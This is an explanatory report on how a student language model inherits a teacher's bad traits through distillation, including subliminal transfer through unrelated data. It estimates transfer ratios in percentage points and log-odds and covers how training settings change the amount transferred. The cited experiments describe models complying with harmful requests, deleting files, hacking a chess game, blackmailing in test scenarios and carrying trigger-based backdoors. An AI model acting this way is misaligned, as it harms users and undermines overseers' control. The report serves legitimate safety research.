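# Estimating how much of a teacher model's bad behaviour a student inherits, and when a small remaining rate matters

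## Teachers, students and inherited behaviour

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered one copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that it complied with 92% of a set of harmful requests. They then trained a second copy only on the first copy's answers to harmless questions. The second copy complied with 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% for a control copy trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same harmless questions.

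Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard way to make a cheap model perform like an expensive one. Along with the teacher's skills, the student often acquires its behavioural tendencies, usually in weaker form. This report calls such a tendency a trait. Examples are blackmailing someone in a test scenario and deleting a file when archiving it would be enough. A model's rate for a trait is the share of its outputs that show the trait on a stated set of prompts. A rate means little without its prompts, because a model that deletes files on one kind of task may never do so on another.

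### How developers distil a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, shifting the weights so that those examples become more probable. To distil a model, a developer collects the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, discards the answers that fail some check, and fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers.

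The checks can be strict. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem from an intermediate version of its model and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 covering writing, translation and factual questions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists further grounds for removing a model-written answer, including heavy repetition, obvious guesswork and a summary that contradicts the reasoning. All these checks test the quality of the answer itself, so a clean, correct answer passes even if the model that wrote it behaves badly on other prompts.

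Some developers train the student to match the teacher's whole list of next-token probabilities, which carries more information per token than sampled text. In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

Developers use distillation mainly because it takes less compute. The Qwen team found that distilling its smaller models took a tenth of the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) that its full four-stage training needed. For an experiment with on-policy distillation, *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours to make the teacher and about 57 to train a student from it. Developers also use distillation to merge models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into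 one final model; *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. In a design like that, the student inherits its good behaviour from the safety teacher and can inherit that teacher's faults in the same way.

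### LoRA, seeds and baselines

Researchers who measure inherited behaviour seldom retrain all of a student's weights. Most use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it as

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W_0$ is one of the model's frozen weight matrices, $B$ and $A$ are the two thin matrices that training adjusts, $r$ is the rank (how thin they are), and $\alpha$ is a number the researcher picks to set the size of the change. Take a square matrix 3,584 numbers wide, the width of Qwen2.5-7B. It holds about 12.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the rank that König and colleagues used, $B$ and $A$ together hold 114,688, less than 1% as many. So LoRA is cheap, but it also restricts the ways in which the student can change, and Nief and colleagues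 found that the rank affects how much of a trait gets through.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. Running one recipe (the same base model, data and settings) with different seeds gives somewhat different students, and sometimes very different ones. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained three students to operate software tools, with the same settings but different seeds. On tasks where deletion was one option among several, the students' rates of choosing deletion first ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

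A student's rate means something only next to a baseline rate, the rate in a comparable model that did not learn from the suspect teacher. The obvious comparison is the original model before any fine-tuning. That can mislead, because fine-tuning on anything may move the rate a little. In the Qwen case the unaltered model complied with 4% of the harmful requests and the control student with 6%, so the control student is the fairer baseline. (On 100 requests the difference between those two is well within chance.)

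Dang and colleagues used three baselines: the original model, a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, and a "format-matched" control. For the control, they trained a teacher on the same 150 tasks as the deletion-prone teacher, in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with its reversible counterpart. A student of that teacher learns to write similar plans for similar problems, so any remaining difference between it and the deletion-prone teacher's student is much harder to attribute to anything but the trait.

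Gaps between rates are in percentage points. A rise from 6% to 60% is 54 percentage points, whereas a 54 *per cent* rise from 6% would end near 9%. König and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 49.7% to 69.4% for the student and 2.8% to 12.5% for the control. These intervals account for chance variation from testing on only 100 requests, but not for variation between training runs, since the experiment had one student per condition. The Dang result suggests that variation between training runs can be the larger of the two.

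### Subliminal learning

It is odd that the Qwen student changed at all, because nothing in its training data was about complying with harmful requests. König and colleagues made their teacher by steering. They averaged the model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, took the difference as a direction associated with refusing, and subtracted some of it while the model was generating. They did not steer the student, but trained it on the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts.

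Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data whose content has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nature published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

In the best-known case of their main experiment, the researchers made a teacher from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers, and a filter removed every completion that did not fit a strict format of digits and separators. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the owl instruction, and asked it in various ways about its favourite animal. According to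 Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite.

A love of owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to a broad range of questions. They also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. The same happened when they trained a student on the teacher's worked solutions to mathematics problems, even though they had kept only solutions with correct answers and reasoning free of misalignment. Students trained on aligned teachers' solutions stayed aligned.

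Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report misalignment rates from a similar experiment on a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used another model as a judge and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful. Their teachers, fine-tuned on bad medical or sports answers, gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary requests, after a filter had removed the misaligned ones, and 25.6% for students trained on answers to mathematics problems. The 6.7% baseline is the rate for the original model, not for a student of an aligned teacher.

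Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits that the filters might have missed, using other language models and reading many examples themselves, but neither method found any. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the number sequences of a teacher that favoured pandas from those of a control. Given one sequence from each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

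*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how the trait passes from teacher to student. The owl instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it produces. Fine-tuning on those numbers pushes the student's activations in nearly the same direction, because that is an efficient way to reproduce them. In the student, that direction also carries the fondness for owls. To test this, the researchers added the student's learned direction to an untrained copy, and the preference appeared. When they undid the shift along that direction in the student, more than half of the trait disappeared. The explanation depends on teacher and student representing things similarly, which is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' finding that the effect mostly fails when the two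 come from different base models.

The effect is real but varies by model and trait. van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it on open models with 10,000 number sequences per student and five seeds for each trait. A Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of completions, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals, and Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. In the discussion under their post, Cloud and colleagues mention that they could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth. A reader there who had repeated the owl experiment found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, up from almost never, so some of what looks like a preference may be a bias toward the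 word.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) weakens the earlier suspicion that only simple tastes and broad personas can pass from teacher to student this way. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess against an engine it could beat only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board. The teacher tried to hack in every episode. Students trained only on its number sequences tried in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The choice of baseline matters here too, since the rise is 47 percentage points over the original model and at least 51 over the controls.

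### Imitation and generalisation

The simplest way for a student to acquire a bad trait is imitation, where the training data contain the behaviour and the student copies it. Dang and colleagues trained their deletion-prone *teacher* this way, by fine-tuning a model on 150 tasks whose correct answer was to delete something. Removing the bad examples should work well against imitation if the filter finds them.

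Generalisation, in which a student trained on mildly or narrowly bad data develops worse behaviour, is harder to catch. The best-known form is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Askin and colleagues cite a model that was trained only on insecure computer code and went on to endorse extremist politics and rule by AI. The training examples need not resemble the eventual behaviour, so a filter that looks for extremist politics would pass all of them. Unlike in subliminal learning, where the content shows no sign of the problem, a careful reader could still see that the code was insecure.

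The distinction is clear for number sequences but less clear for ordinary text, because any filter has a threshold and slightly bad answers can pass it. Some of the 57.6% that Askin and colleagues measured may have come from such answers. They avoided this problem in another version of the experiment by training the student on reference solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher had not written. The teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. Students still reached 21.8%, so a good part of the transfer does not need any bad text.

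Changing the student's base model gives a rougher test. Any model can learn from bad examples, so imitation and generalisation should survive the change, while subliminal transfer mostly should not. The results of the deletion experiment look mixed on this test. Dang and colleagues discarded every training example that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "remove" and "wipe". Students with the teacher's base model still chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of the test tasks, against 1.2% for the original model. But the average rate also rose when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, so some of the effect probably came either from content visible in the text or from fine-tuning on short plans of action in general.

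A developer with a real set of training data will usually not know which of these routes apply, and all of them may. Researchers built the teachers described above to misbehave most of the time. A teacher in actual use is more likely to misbehave once in a hundred or once in ten thousand outputs, and its student may answer many millions of requests. The developer therefore needs to know what student rate to expect from a given teacher rate, and when the remaining rate is small enough to ignore.

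## Turning a teacher's rate into a student's rate

A forecast that a student will misbehave 1% of the time can mean three things. It can mean that each output has a 1% chance of being bad, so a user who asks the same question a hundred times should expect about one bad answer. It can mean that 1% of prompts bring out the behaviour, so one question in a hundred gets a bad answer every time and the others never do. Or it can mean that 1% of training runs produce a student with the trait.

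Suppose a developer trains 100 students on one teacher's outputs, and each student answers a million requests. If every student misbehaves in 1% of its answers, each gives about 10,000 bad answers. If one student always misbehaves and the other 99 never do, that one student gives a million. The average rate is 1% in both cases, but a developer normally releases only one student. In the first case, that student will almost certainly give about 10,000 bad answers. In the second, there is a 99% chance that it gives none and a 1% chance that all its answers are bad.

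The cases also need different tests. Fifty requests would expose the always-bad student, but they would miss a 1% rate spread evenly over all outputs about 60% of the time. If the behaviour appears on only 1% of prompts, the number of different prompts matters, and running ten prompts a hundred times each has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

Experiments measure different probabilities, and it takes some care to tell which. König and colleagues judged answers to 100 different harmful requests, so their 60% is closest to a share of prompts. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured the probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal as its next token, which is the chance for a single output, averaged over 50 questions. Dang and colleagues found that 12 of 15 training runs in one of their settings ended above baseline,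 which is evidence about the chance per run.

An average can hide a lot of variation between runs, so a forecaster who has only the average can miss the possibility of a large rise. When Tang and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher with the same base model, 97% of the students ended up above every control student, and the median rise among those was 35 percentage points. When the two base models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students ended up above every control. The median rise among those was 0.8 points, but the largest was 61 points. These runs differed in their settings as well as their seeds.

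### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the student's rise above its baseline divided by the teacher's rise above its own:

$$\tau = \frac{s - s_0}{t - t_0}$$

Here $t$ is the teacher's rate, $t_0$ is the rate of the unaltered teacher, $s$ is the student's rate and $s_0$ is the rate of a control student. A ratio of 0 means the student's rate equals the control's, and 1 means it rose by as many percentage points as the teacher's. For the Qwen student that complied with 60% of harmful requests, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

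König and colleagues repeated that experiment at five steering strengths on two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They dropped any of the 1,000 harmless prompts for which either the steered or the unsteered teacher had given an unusable answer, such as repetitive text. They then trained one student per steering strength and one control per model, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers to the 100 harmful requests. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, explained in the next subsection.

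| Model | Steering strength | Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Transfer ratio | Ratio in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| | −0.05 | 4% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| | −0.10 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| | −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| | −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| | −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 (control) | 4% | 6% | – | – |
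| | −0.05 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| | −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| | −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| | −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| | −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The ratio of 1.00 for the most weakly steered Qwen teacher is weak evidence of complete transfer, because it is one extra unsafe answer from the student divided by one extra unsafe answer from the teacher. One unsafe answer fewer or more from the student would have changed the ratio to 0 or 2. The negative ratio for Llama is also noise, since that student gave one unsafe answer and its control gave two. When a teacher is barely above its baseline, the denominator is so small that a chance difference of one or two answers can change the ratio greatly.

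Some of the larger ratios are uncertain too. The student of the 23% Qwen teacher complied with 12 requests and its control with 6. If we treat the two counts as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.7. The results for strongly steered teachers are less uncertain. König and colleagues give a 95% interval of 17.5% to 34.3% for the Llama student's 25% rate, which doesn't overlap the control's interval of 0.6% to 7.0%.

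In these results, the ratio of the student's rate to the teacher's depends on how bad the teacher is, even when the base model, prompts and training settings are fixed. Llama students stay between 1% and 5% for every teacher with a rate up to 45%, then reach 25% and 33% for worse teachers. Qwen's ratio nearly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.61, as its teacher gets worse.

The paper attributes Llama's threshold to stronger safety training, which the signal in the data has to overcome. It argues that a weak signal at mild steering cannot fully explain the threshold, because Qwen students picked up the behaviour at the same steering strengths. This argument is not very convincing, because the researchers did not normalise the steering directions, so a strength of −0.10 need not mean the same thing in both models. The Qwen result at that strength is also the one whose interval includes zero. Where the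 threshold lies is uncertain too, because the Llama teacher jumped from 45% to 94% in a single step and nobody trained a student on anything in between.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Part of the trouble may be the unit. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both 9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the number of bad outputs by ten and the second adds less than a fifth. Log-odds treat these very differently. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are

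$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. For rare behaviour, each tenfold change in the rate moves the log-odds by about 2.3.

The last column of the table gives the transfer ratio calculated in log-odds. The worst Qwen teacher's log-odds rose by 5.62, from −3.18 to 2.44, and its student's rose by 3.16 over the control, so the ratio is 0.56. Leaving out the weakest steering, Qwen's ratios run from 0.39 to 0.56, so the largest is 1.5 times the smallest, compared with 1.9 times in percentage points. Using log-odds therefore reduces the problem, but the ratios still climb.

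A fairer test is to take the ratio from a very bad teacher and use it to predict the rate of a milder teacher's student. For Llama, the 94% teacher is the best starting point, because 19% of the 97% teacher's outputs were gibberish or otherwise degenerate. Its ratio predicts a rate for the 45% teacher's student of 13% if calculated in percentage points, or 10% if calculated in log-odds. The actual rate was 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. For Qwen, the 92% teacher's ratio predicts 18% in percentage points or 16% in log-odds for the 23% teacher's student. The actual rate was 12%, with an interval of about 7% to 20%. The log-odds predictions were closer both times, but both scales gave predictions that were too high, and 100 requests are too few to be conclusive.

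The choice can matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose both models have a baseline rate of 0.1% and the student inherits 0.3 of the teacher's rise.

| Teacher's rate | Student's rate, percentage points | Student's rate, log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 27% | 1.5% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of less than two for the 1% teacher and by a factor of 18 for the 90% teacher. The gap depends on how far the teacher's rate is from the baseline, and that distance can be large even for a rare behaviour. With a baseline of one in a million and a 1% teacher, the student's forecast rate is 0.30% on the plain scale and 0.0016% in log-odds, which is nearly 200 times lower.

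An approximation shows why. When both rates are small, the log-odds forecast with a ratio of 0.3 is close to

$$s \approx s_0^{\,0.7}\; t^{\,0.3}$$

so the baseline has more influence on the answer than the teacher does. In percentage points the forecast is $0.7\,s_0 + 0.3\,t$, and a tiny baseline drops out. Someone who forecasts in log-odds therefore needs a good estimate of the baseline. That is awkward, because a few thousand test prompts cannot distinguish a baseline of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

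The choice of scale also depends on how the behaviour transfers in training. Percentage points suit all-or-nothing transfer. If the student copies the teacher completely in 30% of training runs and learns nothing in the rest, its average rise in percentage points is exactly 0.3 of the teacher's. The same holds if every student copies the teacher completely on 30% of prompts and not at all on the others. However, the average may not describe any actual student. Log-odds are the more natural choice if every student moves part of the way on every prompt.

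When the ratio is applied in log-odds, the student's rate also depends on how the teacher's rate is distributed over prompts. A teacher that misbehaves 1% of the time on every prompt gives the student rate of 0.20% in the table. A teacher that misbehaves 90% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and stays at the 0.1% baseline on the others also averages 1%, but applying the ratio prompt by prompt gives a student rate of 0.11%, hardly above baseline. Applying the ratio in percentage points gives 0.37% for both teachers.

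### Does theory favour log-odds?

The most relevant theory does favour log-odds, though its authors built it for another purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, wanted to explain how a data set can teach something that none of its examples mentions. Their key hypothesis is that, for a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

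Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers each, and the angle brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The first describes how the model tends to behave, and the second describes the prompt and response. Most training examples correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with any given behaviour. If enough of these small correlations have the same sign, their sum can produce the behaviour. The researchers used this to pick examples from an ordinary preference data set containing no Spanish, and a student trained on those examples answered in Spanish.

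Lecture notes on this work by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add a working hypothesis about fine-tuning: it mostly moves the model's own vector $\phi$ and leaves the vectors $\psi$ where they were. The step from there to transfer ratios is short. Suppose the teacher's vector has moved by some amount $v$ and the student's moves by a fraction $k$ of it. For any prompt with one bad response and one good one,

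$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \log\frac{\Pr[\text{bad}]}{\Pr[\text{good}]} \approx k\,\langle v,\ \psi_{\text{bad}} - \psi_{\text{good}}\rangle = k\,\Delta_{\text{teacher}} \log\frac{\Pr[\text{bad}]}{\Pr[\text{good}]}$$

When those are the only two responses, this is a constant transfer ratio in log-odds.

This is not yet a usable forecast, for several reasons. The theory predicts only that the student's shift will correlate with the teacher's, not that the two will have a fixed ratio, and it gives no value for $k$. Real behaviours consist of many possible responses, and the log-odds of the whole group need not shift in the same way as those of each member. The linear formula is also an approximation, and an error that is harmless for common responses could far exceed the probability of a one-in-a-million response.

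There is some direct evidence that small influences add up in log-odds, but it comes from prompting, not distillation. In *Model Hypnosis* (2026), researchers put random lists of ten animals into a prompt and asked a Llama and a Qwen model whether they preferred the number 5 or the number 7. They estimated each animal's effect on the log-odds of answering 5 and compared the sum of the ten effects with the model's actual log-odds. The relation was roughly a straight line. Changing the text around the list moved the line up or down without changing its slope, so the animals had about the same effect in log-odds whatever the model's starting preference. This is what we would expect if log-odds are the right scale, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may behave differently.

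### Thresholds and the amount of data

The other dose that matters is the number of examples. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on off-task data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt and tested them on 300 prompts. A control student gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. For students trained on the teacher's data, the rate was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, and human judges gave similar figures. The teacher was the same throughout, so its rate cancels out when we compare transfer ratios. The ratio at 40,000 examples must be 3.6 times the ratio at 10,000, or 1.8 times if measured in log-odds.

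In experiments with harmless preferences, Dong and colleagues also found that small data sets can transmit the wrong trait. Students of a teacher that favoured tigers might at first favour lions. With 1,000 examples, only 2 of 16 animal preferences showed up in the student more strongly than every alternative, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples. A developer who runs a small pilot and tests only for the teacher's trait could therefore see almost nothing, then find the trait in the student trained on the full data set.

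*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a much sharper threshold. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a teacher that agreed with users' false statements more than 90% of the time, then trained students on 100 to 8,000 of its number sequences. At about 250 sequences, the student's rate jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed near that level with more data. They measured agreement crudely, using a small model that compares the meaning of sentences, and tested no amount between 100 and 250 sequences. The result is good evidence that such a jump can happen, but it gives little indication of where to expect one in a modern model.

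A student's rate can jump even when its log-odds rise steadily. Suppose each batch of data adds 2 to the student's log-odds, from a baseline rate of 0.1%. The rate goes to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%. Someone who tested only the first two students might conclude that they were not inheriting the trait, although every batch had the same effect on the log-odds. This may partly explain Llama's threshold, since the log-odds ratio was already 0.22 for the 45% teacher.

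### Teachers with the same rate

All of this relies on the teacher's rate, which only partly predicts the student's. Tang and colleagues made 102 teachers by fine-tuning one small model, Pythia-160M, to prefer dogs, using various settings. They then trained one student on the numbers each teacher generated, with the same recipe every time. How the teachers ranked by strength of preference explained 73.8% of the variation in how the students ranked. But 60 of the teachers gave "dog" a probability above 99%, and their students' probabilities ranged from 3.6% to 96.8%.

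This is partly a ceiling effect. Teachers at 99% and 99.99% differ by less than one percentage point, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Among the 60 strongest teachers, the teachers' ranking still partly predicted the students' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.51), but most of the variation remained unexplained.

How a teacher acquires its trait also affects how much of it the student inherits. In a separate on-policy experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents to make them fond of bears. Putting the statement about bears at the start of each document instead of the end left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced the transfer. Writing the statements in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger but the student's weaker.

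The same researchers did find something like a constant multiplier when they paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. Multiplying one number for the teacher by one number for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Teachers from early stages already had a near-perfect preference for the animal but transmitted little of it, so the teacher's number was not the rate at which it preferred the animal.

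Students can also end up worse than their teachers. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several other models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. They tested how often models doubted that the year is really 2026 and how often they blackmailed someone in a contrived scenario. Teachers with higher rates tended to have students with higher rates. But the students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that the student picks up the role-playing. If so, the student's blackmail rate depends on how much role-playing it learns, and the teacher's blackmail rate is only a proxy for that. When the team mixed in another source's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers,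 while a smaller share was enough for blackmail.

### Rare behaviours

The clear rises in the table come from teachers that misbehaved at least 59% of the time, and most of the other teachers with a known rate misbehaved at least that often. Applying any of these ratios to a teacher that misbehaves in 1% of its outputs is an extrapolation, and an extreme one if the teacher misbehaves in only one output in ten thousand.

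The lowest teacher rates in the table, 4% and 5%, are low enough to be relevant here, but 100 requests are too few to tell whether those teachers' students changed. Blank and colleagues steered one teacher toward baby talk and another toward Gen-Z slang. Even at the most effective steering strength they found, both teachers showed the trait less than 20% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences learned the steering direction, but the behaviour did not transfer. This is mildly reassuring, but the behaviour probably failed to transfer because the directions captured the traits poorly. With a direction that captures a trait well, the behaviour might transfer even from a teacher that rarely shows it.

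A behaviour can also be rare because it needs an unusual prompt. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and otherwise to behave normally. With the most effective trigger, a combination of common words, the teachers refused 99–100% of triggered requests. Students trained on text the teachers had written refused at most 3% of them, close to the untrained models' 0–1.5%. But students trained to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, without seeing any examples of the triggered refusal. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the teacher's average rate of triggered refusal would be about 0.01% whichever way the student was trained. A developer could not predict from that average whether the student would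 show almost none of the behaviour on triggered requests or nearly all of it.

For a behaviour spread thinly over all outputs, the table at least shows roughly how uncertain the student's rate is. With a 1% teacher and a 0.1% baseline again, the ratios from Llama's 45% teacher give a student rate of about 0.16% on either scale. The ratios from Qwen's 92% teacher give 0.37% on the log-odds scale and 0.65% on the percentage-point scale. These estimates span a fourfold range before allowing for differences between seeds, and the student could stay at its baseline if there is a threshold teacher rate below which the behaviour doesn't transfer.

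A direct test would take a manageable number of outputs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a student at 0.37% from a control at 0.1%, a researcher would need about 5,000 outputs from each, or about 23,000 from each if the student were at 0.20%. None of the experiments described here tested a 1% teacher on that scale, so the ratio that a developer most needs has not been measured.

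## How training settings change the amount transferred

Students trained on the same data from the same teacher can inherit almost none of a trait or nearly all of it, depending on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% when they trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A developer who ran only the first experiment might well have concluded that the data was safe.

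### The theorem of Cloud and colleagues

There is a mathematical reason to expect some transfer when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved it for the simplest case, in which each model takes a single training step. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The following argument is for a student that minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

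1. Both models start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step of size $\varepsilon$ on its own loss $L_T$, which might measure how improbable the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl" is under the model. Its weights become $\theta_0 + \varepsilon v$, where $v = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$.
2. On a prompt $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $\varepsilon J(x)v$, where the matrix $J(x)$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight.
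3. The student takes one step of size $\alpha$ towards the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. Its weights move by about $\alpha\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[J(x)^\top J(x)]\,v$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts.
4. The teacher's loss, measured on the student, therefore changes by about

$$\Delta L_T \approx -\alpha\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)v\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step cannot make the student worse on the teacher's loss. The argument holds even if the prompts are unrelated to owls.

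This is a weak guarantee, because the lower bound is zero. If the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the training prompts, then $J(x)v = 0$ and nothing transfers. Even when something does transfer, the theorem doesn't determine how much. A student whose chance of naming the owl rises from one in a million to two in a million satisfies it. The theorem also covers only the teacher's own loss, so other behaviours can become more or less common.

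Real distillation also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at the shared starting point. The theorem assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full, unfiltered outputs, while most experiments use sampled text and discard some of it. The best-known owl experiment creates its teacher with a system prompt instead of a training step, so the theorem does not cover it.

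*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies subliminal learning over many training steps in a toy case. The teacher was a small network trained to read handwritten digits. Besides its ten digit outputs, it had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

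On about 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But when the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So a weak push can transfer a trait if it persists over many steps, and a change of settings could plausibly strengthen or overwhelm it.

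The formula may also explain why transfer is usually partial. If the student trains until it matches the teacher on the training prompts, and all the changes stay small, it recovers only the part of the teacher's change that affects outputs on those prompts. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this on ordinary as well as quantum image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits.

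In a small fully connected network, an estimated 11% of the relevant change was visible through the digit outputs, and the student made the confusion 0.41 times as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks (a standard design for images), both figures were about zero. The theory correctly predicted which networks would transfer more, but its predictions of the amount were well off. In a separate test with noise images, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting weights, where the small-change approximation breaks down.

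### Steering-vector distillation

The theorem doesn't explain why a language model picks up one taste and not another. Blank and colleagues (June 2026) go further towards explaining this with their account that the student learns the teacher's shift in activations. They found the direction of that shift by running the model on the same prompts with the trait instruction and with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations. When they removed this direction while the teacher was generating numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student, even though the instruction was still in the prompt. When they dropped the instruction and only added the direction, the trait did transfer.

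On this account, a trait should transfer only if adding its direction to an untrained model (steering) brings the trait out. Blank and colleagues tested this with preferences for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The better steering worked, the more strongly the student tended to acquire the preference (a rank correlation of 0.75). The four preferences that steering never brought out, for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, did not transfer. Steering did bring out a preference for peacocks, which the student had not acquired after two passes over the data but had after ten.

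That would make steering an easy way to screen for traits that might transfer, but it may add little to measuring the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is easier. Tang and colleagues also found that steering predicted transfer in Pythia-160M, but they could no longer detect a relationship once they accounted for that preference.

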